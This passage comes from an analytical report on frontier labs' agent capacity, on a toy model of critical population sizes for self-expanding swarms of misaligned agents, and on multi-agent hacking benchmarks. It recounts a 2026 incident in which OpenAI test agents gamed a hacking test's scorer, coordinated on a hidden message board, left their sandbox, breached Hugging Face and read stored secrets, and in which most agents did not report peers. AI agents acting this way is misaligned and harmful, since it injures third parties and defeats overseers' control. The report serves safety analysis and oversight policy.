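| Kimi K2.6 on the whole fleet | 2.9 million agents | 35 million agents |
| A model four times as costly, on the whole fleet | 0.7 million | 8.7 million |
| The same model on half the fleet | 0.36 million | 4.4 million |

OpenAI used roughly half its chips for research and training in 2025. To run agents on more than half, it would have had to use chips that were serving customers. The labs have little spare capacity; by May 2026, Anthropic was reducing its customers' quotas at busy hours.

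Measurements on real hardware give a similar range. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve before its responses become too slow. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 served 57.5 agents and the older H200 served 1.4 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large Chinese model, at about 30 tokens a second. That is about 23 agents per H100e for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. A fleet the size of OpenAI's could therefore run 40 million agents if it were all GB300s, or 2.4 million if it were all H200s, though OpenAI had both newer and older chips.

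The true gap between the two chips is probably smaller, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and cautions that that setup may have more room to improve.

Applying the benchmark's per-megawatt figures to a company's total power overstates how many agents it can run, because the figures count only the power used by the accelerators and their memory. NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300, which would put 117 million agents on OpenAI's 1.9 GW. A GB200 draws 2,090 watts when its share of the server and networking is included. At that rate, 1.9 GW supports about 900,000 chips, or 52 million agents.

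### A million workers per gigawatt

Dwarkesh suggested a much simpler estimate in his interview with Dylan Patel, that a gigawatt could sustain roughly a million white-collar workers. By that rule, OpenAI's 1.9 GW could have run 1.9 million, or about one per H100e. Dwarkesh was estimating how much revenue a gigawatt might earn if AI could fully replace a software engineer, and he gave no calculation for the million. His figure is still reasonable and fairly cautious for a frontier model, since the table implies 0.4 to 5 agents per H100e.

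Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gave a higher estimate in 2025, 7 million digital workers on the roughly 480,000 H100e that OpenAI was then using for inference. That is about 15 workers per H100e. The 90% interval for the total runs from 400,000 to around 300 million workers.

Much of that uncertainty comes from the definition of a worker. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models wrote about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would be the output of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to finish a software task that takes a person an hour. If a worker is defined as completing eight such tasks a day, the same tokens amount to 2.4 to 24 million workers. A third method, dividing OpenAI's computing speed by a common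 estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000 workers.

The formula avoids this problem by counting running agents, regardless of what they accomplish, so its results don't represent numbers of human hackers.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The model's size is one cause. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. Kimi K3 is too big to fit on a single server of Nvidia B200 chips.

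*Batching*, which means serving many agents at once, has an even larger effect. To write one token, the chips have to read the whole model from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. They can use the same reading to write a token for every other agent in the batch. In Epoch AI's theoretical model, a rack of 72 GB200s takes this long to write 1,000 tokens for each of *B* agents, if each request starts with 8,000 tokens:

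*time = 869 + 0.5B milliseconds, for up to about 870 agents*

One agent with the entire rack to itself would generate about 1,150 tokens a second, while 869 agents sharing the rack would generate about 670,000 tokens a second in total. Beyond 869 agents, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so adding more only makes each one slower. Estimates of agents per chip assume that a lab runs agents in large batches, because a few agents running alone would need far more compute each.

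Long sessions limit batch size because the chips must also keep a record of each session in memory. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions on a server with eight B300 chips, with each record holding about 112,000 tokens. The B200 has less memory, and even with 196 sessions it had to fetch about a fifth of the records from slower storage.

Agents can reuse most of these records. In real coding sessions, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, but the model had already processed most of the input on an earlier turn. Epoch AI's estimate treats every request as new, so the low case in the table is probably too low for the newest chips. It may be about right for older chips or a model larger than GPT-5.5.

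A system can also serve fewer agents as the required speed rises through Artificial Analysis's targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. More reasoning mostly makes each agent occupy its share of the chips for longer. An agent that thinks for ten times as many tokens doesn't need more chips at any given moment unless its record grows.

Agents spend part of their time waiting for commands to finish. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* simulates waits of up to five seconds, with a median of about one second. A hacking agent might wait several minutes for a network scan. The chips can serve other agents in the meantime, so a lab could run more hacking agents than the benchmark suggests.

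### How much compute the known runs used

The largest run with published figures is the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents were working at once in the group that found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. At one agent per H100e, they would have used about 0.6% of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations in around 50 hours. At the same ratio, they would have used less than 0.01% of the fleet.

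The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, each averaged 41 tokens a second, close to the speed paying customers get, and together they averaged about 410,000. One rack of 72 GB200s could generate nearly that many tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 on short requests, but OpenAI used a much more capable model, and its agents probably had far more to read.

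The cost gives a better idea of how much compute they needed. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At $2 per H100e-hour, that could mean:

| If the run cost | Chips in use for 88 hours | H100e per agent | Part of the end-2025 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 11,000 H100e | 1.1 | 0.7% |
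| $5 million | 28,000 H100e | 2.8 | 1.6% |
| $9 million | 51,000 H100e | 5.1 | 2.9% |

Token prices point to the lower half of this range. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. If half of that is profit, the compute cost about $3.3 million, enough for 1.8 H100e per agent. This estimate leaves out the tokens the agents read, and the internal model may cost more to run than Astra.

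So these agents probably used more compute each than the rule of thumb assumes, perhaps two or three times as much. Even at that rate, the run needed only 1 to 2% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had many more by September 2026.

The Hugging Face incident was smaller. At one agent per H100e, the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board would have used 0.07% of the end-2025 fleet, and the 700 that joined the attack would have used 0.04%. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. If 30,000 were running at once, the test would have used just under 2% of the fleet.

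There is no sign that the attacking agents used unusually large amounts of compute at any one moment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the main model involved as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", so it probably cost about as much to run as a commercial product. The agents were unusual in how long they could continue. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI gave some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can get. Some had enough to run for many days. An agent writing 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million tokens a day, consistent with Wijk and colleagues' finding that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

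Even at three H100 equivalents each, the 1,200 agents would have used about 0.2% of the fleet, so the fleet's size did not limit the attack. A larger fleet would matter only if a future swarm could take over much more of it, or if someone deliberately assigned the swarm more.

### Amount and share

In the formula, the number of agents a company can run depends on how many chips it uses, not on its share of the world's compute.

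The number of agents a company can run can grow much faster than its share of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI had only kept its share constant, it could still have run three times as many agents at the end of the year as at the beginning. A lab whose compute doubles while the world's triples can run twice as many agents, even though its share falls by a third.

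People debating this issue tend to confuse how much compute a company has with its share of the world's total, because both change when chips move between companies. Both rose for Anthropic when it took over Colossus 1. Over several years, though, growth in the world's total compute is likely to account for most of the increase in the number of agents a lab can run. Capping each lab's share would do little to stop that increase.

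A lab's share of the world's compute affects how much compute defenders and rivals have relative to the lab. If the lab's share is *s*, everyone else combined has *(1 − s)/s* times as much compute as the lab. That is only twice as much when the lab has a third of the total, and the same amount when it has half.

Concentration also reduces the number of places where a failure could start. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance each year of losing control of all its agents, the failures are unrelated, and the labs divide a fixed stock of chips equally. With two labs, the chance of at least one failure in a year is just under 10%. With twenty, it is 64%, but each failure involves a tenth as many agents. The average number of agents that labs lose control of each year is the same in both cases.

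Whether two large labs or twenty small ones are more dangerous depends on how damage grows with the number of agents. If 1,000 agents can do about as much harm as a million, twenty labs would cause ten times as much damage on average, because they would fail ten times as often. If a million agents can do something that 100,000 can't do at all, two large labs could be worse. The 5% is only an illustration, and small labs might well have a higher risk of failure because they have less money to spend on security.

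## Whether more agents are more capable against networks

A larger group of agents can attack more networks at once, roughly in proportion to its size. It is less clear that a larger group can break into a network that a smaller one can't. In OpenAI's published security results, each doubling of the number of agents eliminated only about 2 to 5% of the remaining failures. Those results stop at 16 agents, so claims about much larger groups rest on theory or on tests of other skills.

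Crawley and Tanaka have the most explicit theory, which they borrow from ecology. Populations of some species die out below a certain size but grow above it, because the animals help one another survive. The ecologists Allee and Bowen found early evidence of such help in 1932, when goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Crawley and Tanaka ask whether misaligned agents that cooperate could have a similar tipping point. They call their model a toy theory and don't claim that any existing group of agents is near that point.

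### Agents that work alone

In the model, agents repeatedly try to increase their number. They might steal access to a company's AI model and use it to run another agent, take over a server with AI chips, or recruit an agent that is already running, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. The population also loses agents as budgets run out, credentials expire and defenders shut agents down.

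| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of active agents |
| τ | average length of one attempt to add agents |
| q | chance that an agent working alone succeeds in an attempt |
| p(N) | chance that N agents working together succeed in an attempt |
| κ | agents added per existing agent when an attempt succeeds |
| μ | fraction of agents lost during one attempt |

If every agent works alone, the population changes at this rate:

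*τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)*

During one attempt, the population gains κqN agents and loses μN. It grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller.

Suppose that each success adds one agent (κ = 1) and that a fifth of the agents are lost during each attempt (μ = 0.2). The population then grows only if the success rate is above 20%. If the rate is 10%, 100 agents gain 10 and lose 20, and 10,000 agents gain 1,000 and lose 2,000. Both populations shrink by 10% with each round of attempts, so the larger one takes longer to die out but still does.

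### How cooperation creates a critical population

Now suppose that all the agents work together on one attempt at a time. The equation keeps its form, but the success rate depends on how many agents there are:

*τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)*

The population still needs a success rate of μ/κ to break even, but a large group may reach that rate when a small group of identical agents can't.

To work out p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through possible sequences of actions, most of which lead nowhere. If there are ten options at each step, searching one step further ahead takes ten times as much work. They assume that each further step turns a fixed fraction of the remaining failures into successes. They also assume that N agents can divide the search among themselves and do N times the work of one. Together these assumptions give:

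*p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)*

Here N_ref is the size of a tested group, and p_ref is its success rate. The exponent β, called the *collaboration gain*, sets how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). In terms of the search, β equals ρ/ln B, where B is the number of options at each step and ρ is the rate at which searching deeper eliminates failures.

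Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the *critical population*, above which the group gains agents faster than it loses them:

*N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)*

This number exists only if κ is greater than μ. Otherwise the population would shrink even if every attempt succeeded.

### A worked example

Crawley and Tanaka imagine a lab that tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. To reach the break-even rate of 20%, the chance of failure has to fall from 0.9 to 0.8, a ratio of 1.125. With a β of 0.035, raising 1.125 to the power 1/0.035 gives about 29, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical population of about 463. The lab would see its 16 agents dwindle and might conclude that the model was safe, although 500 of the same agents could grow in number.

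The same formula can be carried on to larger groups. The last column assumes, as before, that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2.

| Agents | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average change in numbers per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | +2% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8% |
| 100,000 | 34% | +14% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% | +19% |

Going from 10,000 agents to a million raises the success rate by only 11 percentage points. At this β, halving the chance of failure would take about 400 million times as many agents. The model still produces a sharp threshold, even though the number of agents has a very weak effect, because a small change in the success rate can turn slow decline into slow growth.

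For the same reason, the threshold moves a great deal when the inputs change slightly:

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | about 463 |
| β is 0.02 | about 5,800 |
| β is 0.07 | about 86 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | about 90 |
| Break-even rate is 30% | about 21,000 |
| Break-even rate is 40% | about 1.7 million |

The last two rows are encouraging for defenders. If defenders removed agents twice as fast, the break-even rate would double to 40% and the critical population would rise more than 3,000-fold. But a modest improvement in the model, enough for the same 16 agents to succeed 15% of the time, would cut the critical population by four-fifths.

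Whether concentrated compute matters also depends on where the threshold lies. At one H100e per agent and $2 an hour, running 463 agents costs about $22,000 a day, which a well-funded criminal group could afford. Running 1.7 million would cost about $80 million a day and take nearly all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A lab's large fleet makes the most difference if the threshold lies between these extremes, at a number of agents the lab could run but outsiders could not. Outsiders would probably also use a weaker open-weight model, which would raise their threshold.

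### Where the assumptions could fail

The model assumes that a population of any size loses the same fraction of its agents during every attempt. But 10,000 agents leave more traces than 16, and one discovery can expose many of them. If the agents all depend on one company's AI model, that company might remove them all at once. Crawley and Tanaka say the model could be changed so that μ rises with N, which would raise the threshold and might eliminate it.

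Newer models don't seem to be getting much better at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, found that Astra succeeded in 52% of evasion challenges, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85%.

The formula also assumes that larger groups gain more from each success, so 10,000 agents would gain a hundred times as many new agents as 100 would. This could happen if the group finds a way in that every member can then use separately, but not if a success yields a fixed amount, such as one stolen account.

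If each success provided enough compute for 50 more agents, however many were already running, and the example's other numbers stayed the same, the population would settle at about 30 agents rather than keep growing. Even if each success provided more compute at first, the amount would probably shrink as the agents used up the easiest targets. Irregular found that Astra could attack a range of real-world systems but not fully hardened ones.

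Misaligned agents inside a lab could also recruit the lab's other agents. A lab with more compute runs more agents, so more could join. But the group can't keep growing this way once there are no agents left to recruit.

**Communication.** Large groups may duplicate work or spend their time reading one another's messages. Crawley and Tanaka try three less favourable versions of the formula with the same example:

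| How useful work changes with the number of agents | The population grows if it has |
|---|---|
| In proportion | more than 463 agents |
| More slowly, as N^0.72 | more than 1,714 |
| Levels off at a scale of 1,500 agents | more than 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | between 761 and 2,610 |

When work levels off, a critical population exists only if β is above about 0.026. When work peaks and then falls, β has to be above about 0.033, and a group of 10,000 agents shrinks. Agents that got in one another's way could split into smaller groups, so this last case is less of a problem for the theory than it seems.

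The equation tracks the average population, which can be misleading when a whole group's growth depends on one joint attempt. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, a group of 463 agents succeeds about once in five attempts. A success multiplies its size by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8, so one success and four failures leave 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 74%, of the original agents. The average stays constant only because a few lucky groups grow very large. With these values, growth becomes the typical result at about 7,800 agents. If each attempt changed the population by less, the typical result would be closer to the average.

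### What OpenAI's security data show

These calculations are worth little without a measured β, and nobody has published one for adding agents, the task in the model. The closest evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which reports results for one, four and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark that tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known flaw in complex software. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2%, and its "ultra" setting, which runs four agents by default, scored 74.3%.

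Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the results at each of five levels of reasoning effort and got values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. With the rest of their example unchanged, the critical population falls from about 1,800 at the lowest β to 88 at the highest. One of the five values is too low for any threshold to exist in the version where work levels off, and two are too low in the version where it peaks.

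They are right to treat these fits as a consistency check, since each uses only three points and OpenAI didn't report how many trials it ran. Many curves that pass near the points at 1, 4 and 16 agents would give very different values at 10,000.

Extra agents helped much more on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where β ranged from 0.113 to 0.328, meaning that doubling the number of agents eliminated 8 to 20% of the remaining failures. This may be because agents can look for facts in different places without knowing much about one another's work, while an exploit usually needs several pieces that fit together.

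A better model helped far more than extra agents did. GPT-5.5 had scored 45.8% on SEC-Bench Pro, so moving to GPT-5.6 Sol eliminated nearly half of the failures. Even at the highest fitted β, achieving the same reduction by adding agents would take about 9,500 times as many. If that held, one generation of models would matter more than any plausible difference in fleet size, but the estimate extrapolates far beyond 16 agents.

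Each agent in OpenAI's teams also wrote less as the team grew. Crawley and Tanaka estimate from their fit that 16 agents produced only about 4.5 times as many tokens as one agent on the security test. Adding agents may therefore have had a weak effect partly because 16 agents did less than 16 times the work of one.

### More compute for the same attack

Giving a model more tokens or time, like adding agents, may turn some failures into successes. On ExploitGym, where agents must turn real-world vulnerabilities into working exploits, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.9% of the time with two hours and 33.7% with six. Tripling the time eliminated about 12% of the failures.

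Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how many steps of a longer attack a model completes as it spends more tokens, up to 100 million. The test uses the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in three of ten attempts. The network has about 20 machines, and the model starts with access to it. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

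Crawley and Tanaka describe progress as rising roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar number of steps. Their formula produces this pattern over a modest range. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, which benefit more from a larger token budget. If that continues, labs with plenty of compute will gain more from it with each generation of models.

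Results still depended heavily on the model at the same budget. AISI reported that, over ten attempts each, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulated network that no model had finished before.

These tests measure the number of tokens used, not the number of agents. A thousand agents can use 100 million tokens a thousand times as fast as one agent, but they have to pass their findings to one another, while a single agent can build on everything it has learned. The simulated networks also had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the tests can't show whether using more compute makes an attacker easier to catch.

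### Groups of up to 1,024 agents

The largest controlled test of how the number of agents affects capability is in programming. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents rebuild existing programs from scratch without seeing the source code or using the internet. Every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and every group had six hours. No agent was in charge, so each chose its own part of the work, told the others what it had chosen, and merged the result into a shared copy of the program.

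The researchers used the five hardest of the benchmark's 200 tasks and scored each program by the share of hidden tests it passed. The average score was 19% for one agent, 21% for eight, 27% for 32 and 29% for 128. On one task, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, they tested up to 1,024 agents, and the score rose from 34% for one agent to 51% for 128 and 55% for 1,024.

Treating failed tests as failures in Crawley and Tanaka's formula is only a loose comparison, but it gives a β of about 0.026 for the five-task average. For pandoc, β is about 0.06 up to 128 agents and 0.04 from 128 to 1,024. These values are in the same range as those from the security fits. However, the 1,024-agent run is probably a favourable case, because extra agents had already helped more on pandoc than on the average task.

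The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of cooperation from the benefit of compute, because Zhan and colleagues let total compute grow with the number of agents. The group of 1,024 used about seven times as many agent-hours as the group of 128. This is still the relevant comparison for a lab deciding how much of its fleet to use, since the lab would be adding chips along with agents.

The experiment does show that very large groups of agents can coordinate. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) had already reported effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents. In the newer experiment, agents in the group of 128 began choosing reviewers for their experience and agreed on standard ways to merge code. At 1,024, several agents took on the same specialist role, so that others could take over when one failed. This weakens the case that congestion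 will keep a swarm small, at least when its members share a workspace and a goal.

Speed may matter more to an attacker than the final scores. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while 32 agents needed an hour and eight needed an hour and a half. Crawley and Tanaka keep the length of an attempt fixed, but if defenders remove agents at a steady hourly rate, the group loses about half as many agents in an attempt that takes half as long. In the worked example, halving the time would lower the break-even rate from 20% to 10%, which 16 agents already reach. Large numbers could therefore help a swarm grow even if β is tiny, provided that more agents speed up hacking as they did programming.

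### The same compute divided among more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent given the same amount of compute. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, of up to four agents, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. The teams did no better on average, with a mean change of −0.3%.

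Results varied widely around this average, depending on the task. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. All the teams did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in the game Minecraft, because each step depended on the one before and the agents wasted effort telling one another things they could already see. Teams generally stopped helping on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

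One of the benchmarks Kim and colleagues used was a set of command-line jobs, some of which were security tasks. Agents working separately scored 2% better on it than a single agent, while a team with a coordinator scored 19% worse. But the study used only 20 of the jobs, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

OpenAI's four agents outperformed a single agent, even though that agent already scored 71%, well above the 45% limit. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI let the team use more tokens. A lab with spare compute can do the same, but an outsider with a fixed budget may get better results by giving one agent more time to think.

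Agents attacking a single well-defended network can search for flaws in parallel, but they often can't explore the next part of the network until one of them has got into it. An attack on thousands of separate networks is easy to divide among agents, and they barely need to cooperate.

### How a team is organised

Giving agents suitable roles can matter more than adding agents. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 team on 14 real web vulnerabilities that the model hadn't seen in training, using sandboxed copies of the software. One agent explored and planned, another managed the work, and six specialised in particular attacks.

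The team of agents exploited the vulnerability in 18% of single attempts, 4.3 times the rate of one GPT-4 agent. Given five attempts, it exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities, twice as many as the single agent. When Zhu and colleagues removed the planner and manager and called the specialists at random, the team's single-attempt success rate fell to a thirteenth of its original level.

The team's results also show how much copies of one model tend to fail on the same vulnerabilities. The model succeeded in 18% of its attempts. If those attempts had been independent, it would have had a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The actual rate was 42%, because the model failed on some vulnerabilities every time. A million agents with the same weaknesses may therefore do little better than a thousand.

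GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model can do much of the planning that once required a separate agent. The success rates are therefore out of date. Zhu and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the team, so their experiment can't be used to estimate β.

### Raising the numbers gradually

Crawley and Tanaka want labs to measure β before they deploy agents in numbers nobody has tested. They propose *population pacing*, in which a lab increases the number of agents in steps, inside a controlled environment, and measures how their success at hacking changes. The lab would then estimate the critical population from the results and keep its deployments below that number. They see this as a second way to limit risk, alongside Amodei's proposal to slow the growth in what each model can do.

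A lab would use the accompanying tests, called *ecological red teaming*, to look for groups of agents that can add members. Most existing tests of multi-agent systems keep the number of agents fixed and check for failures such as collusion or sabotage. The lab would also have to measure how many agents a success could support (κ) and how quickly defenders would shut unauthorised agents down (μ). It would have to repeat the work for every new model, since a more capable model lowers the threshold.

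The effect of a small increase in the number of agents is hard to measure if β is as low as the security data suggest. In the worked example, going from 16 agents to 64 raises the success rate from 10% to 14%, and a lab would need roughly 900 attempts at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Going from 16 to 1,024 raises the rate from 10% to 22%, which takes about 140 attempts at each size to detect. But such a large increase gives up some of the caution that pacing is meant to provide.

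A frontier lab could afford this. If each attempt lasted six hours, with one H100e per agent at $2 an hour, 140 attempts with 1,024 agents each would cost about $1.7 million. Counting the agents would be harder. A lab that counted only its official teams would have missed the group that formed on OpenAI's message board in July. The threshold should apply to the number of agents that could find a way to communicate, which may be far larger than any team the lab set up.

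## Whether companies can see and stop agents on their own compute

OpenAI could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face at any time, because they ran on machines it used. Its staff saw the first signs of trouble in late May 2026, more than six weeks before the break-in. They began stopping the tests on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Several people at OpenAI noticed parts of what the agents were doing during those weeks, but nobody with the authority to act understood all of it.

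### The test and the message board

The agents were taking the hacking test ExploitGym. To pass one of its 898 tasks, an agent has to retrieve a secret code, called the *flag*, to prove that its attack works. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents' sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to the company's August technical report. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, so agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

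The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, the board's roughly 1,200 users had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

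The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and hundreds of others worked on its projects. The agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. They also duplicated work, and one complained that another kept ignoring its requests to pause.

The agents did all this to pass the test. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they went to Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer, though many also hoped to find solutions there.

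The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting what they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

### The attack and the damage

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. That afternoon they began running commands on Hugging Face's systems, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one system to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

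Many of the agents recognised that this was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to join. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered telling a human, but none of them did. A company therefore can't rely on its agents to report what other agents are doing.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the production systems that process datasets for Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used an account at another company to store what they had taken. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

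The damage could have been much worse. One agent noticed that a key it held could delete running Hugging Face machines, but decided not to delete any.

The attack lasted 4.5 days according to Hugging Face's timeline, as reported in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. OpenAI dates the break-in itself to 11–13 July, so the longer figure probably includes the agents' preparations.

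The attack wound down before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's technical report describes four occasions on which its staff or its security tools picked up the agents' activity:

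| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Investigating an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
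| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The June alert is the hardest to excuse, because the people who investigated it found the message board two weeks before the break-in and let the test go on. OpenAI wiped the messages when it rebuilt the service in July, but the leaders handling the incident still didn't realise that agents had been cooperating. The agents had a new board within about a day of the restart.

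OpenAI had another chance to make the connection on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, the first shutdowns came at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At least some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model, and they reused material that the July attackers had left behind. So shutting down one group of agents doesn't necessarily end the threat if a later group can find its work.

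Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents managed to resist when the company finally gave the order to cut off their compute. The cutoff worked, as Lee's argument about a "leash" would predict, but finding every copy took longer. OpenAI had reports by 23 July that all work using the main model's family had stopped, and then found one more version running on 29 July.

The size of OpenAI's fleet probably made the agents on the message board harder to notice, since they used only a tiny fraction of it. At one H100e each, they would have used 60% of a fleet of 2,000 H100e, and somebody would probably have asked why. The earlier group was exposed because it overloaded a software service and caused an outage, which had nothing to do with how many AI chips it was using.

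### What the outside investigators could check

Much of what is known about the agents' motives and cooperation comes from Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its offices, but it invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them more records each time. They started with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board.

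They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself contributed. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's response, or how training had produced the behaviour. The history of missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account.

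*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that this account includes essentially none of the models' or employees' reasoning in their own words. The employees' reasoning matters most because it would help explain why those who investigated the June alert thought the test could continue.

The investigators couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of access for free. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, but they made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysis agents lied but couldn't rule it out.

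The investigators' findings about message activity are more trustworthy than their account of why agents joined the attack, which depends much more on the AI analysis. They counted messages with simple text searches and traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. From this sample, they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind more than 95% of the activity on the board. They also report that 97 of 100 agents wanted information about the scorer. That general pattern is probably right, but the exact number may be wrong.

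OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

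### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of past ones. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The two victims Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

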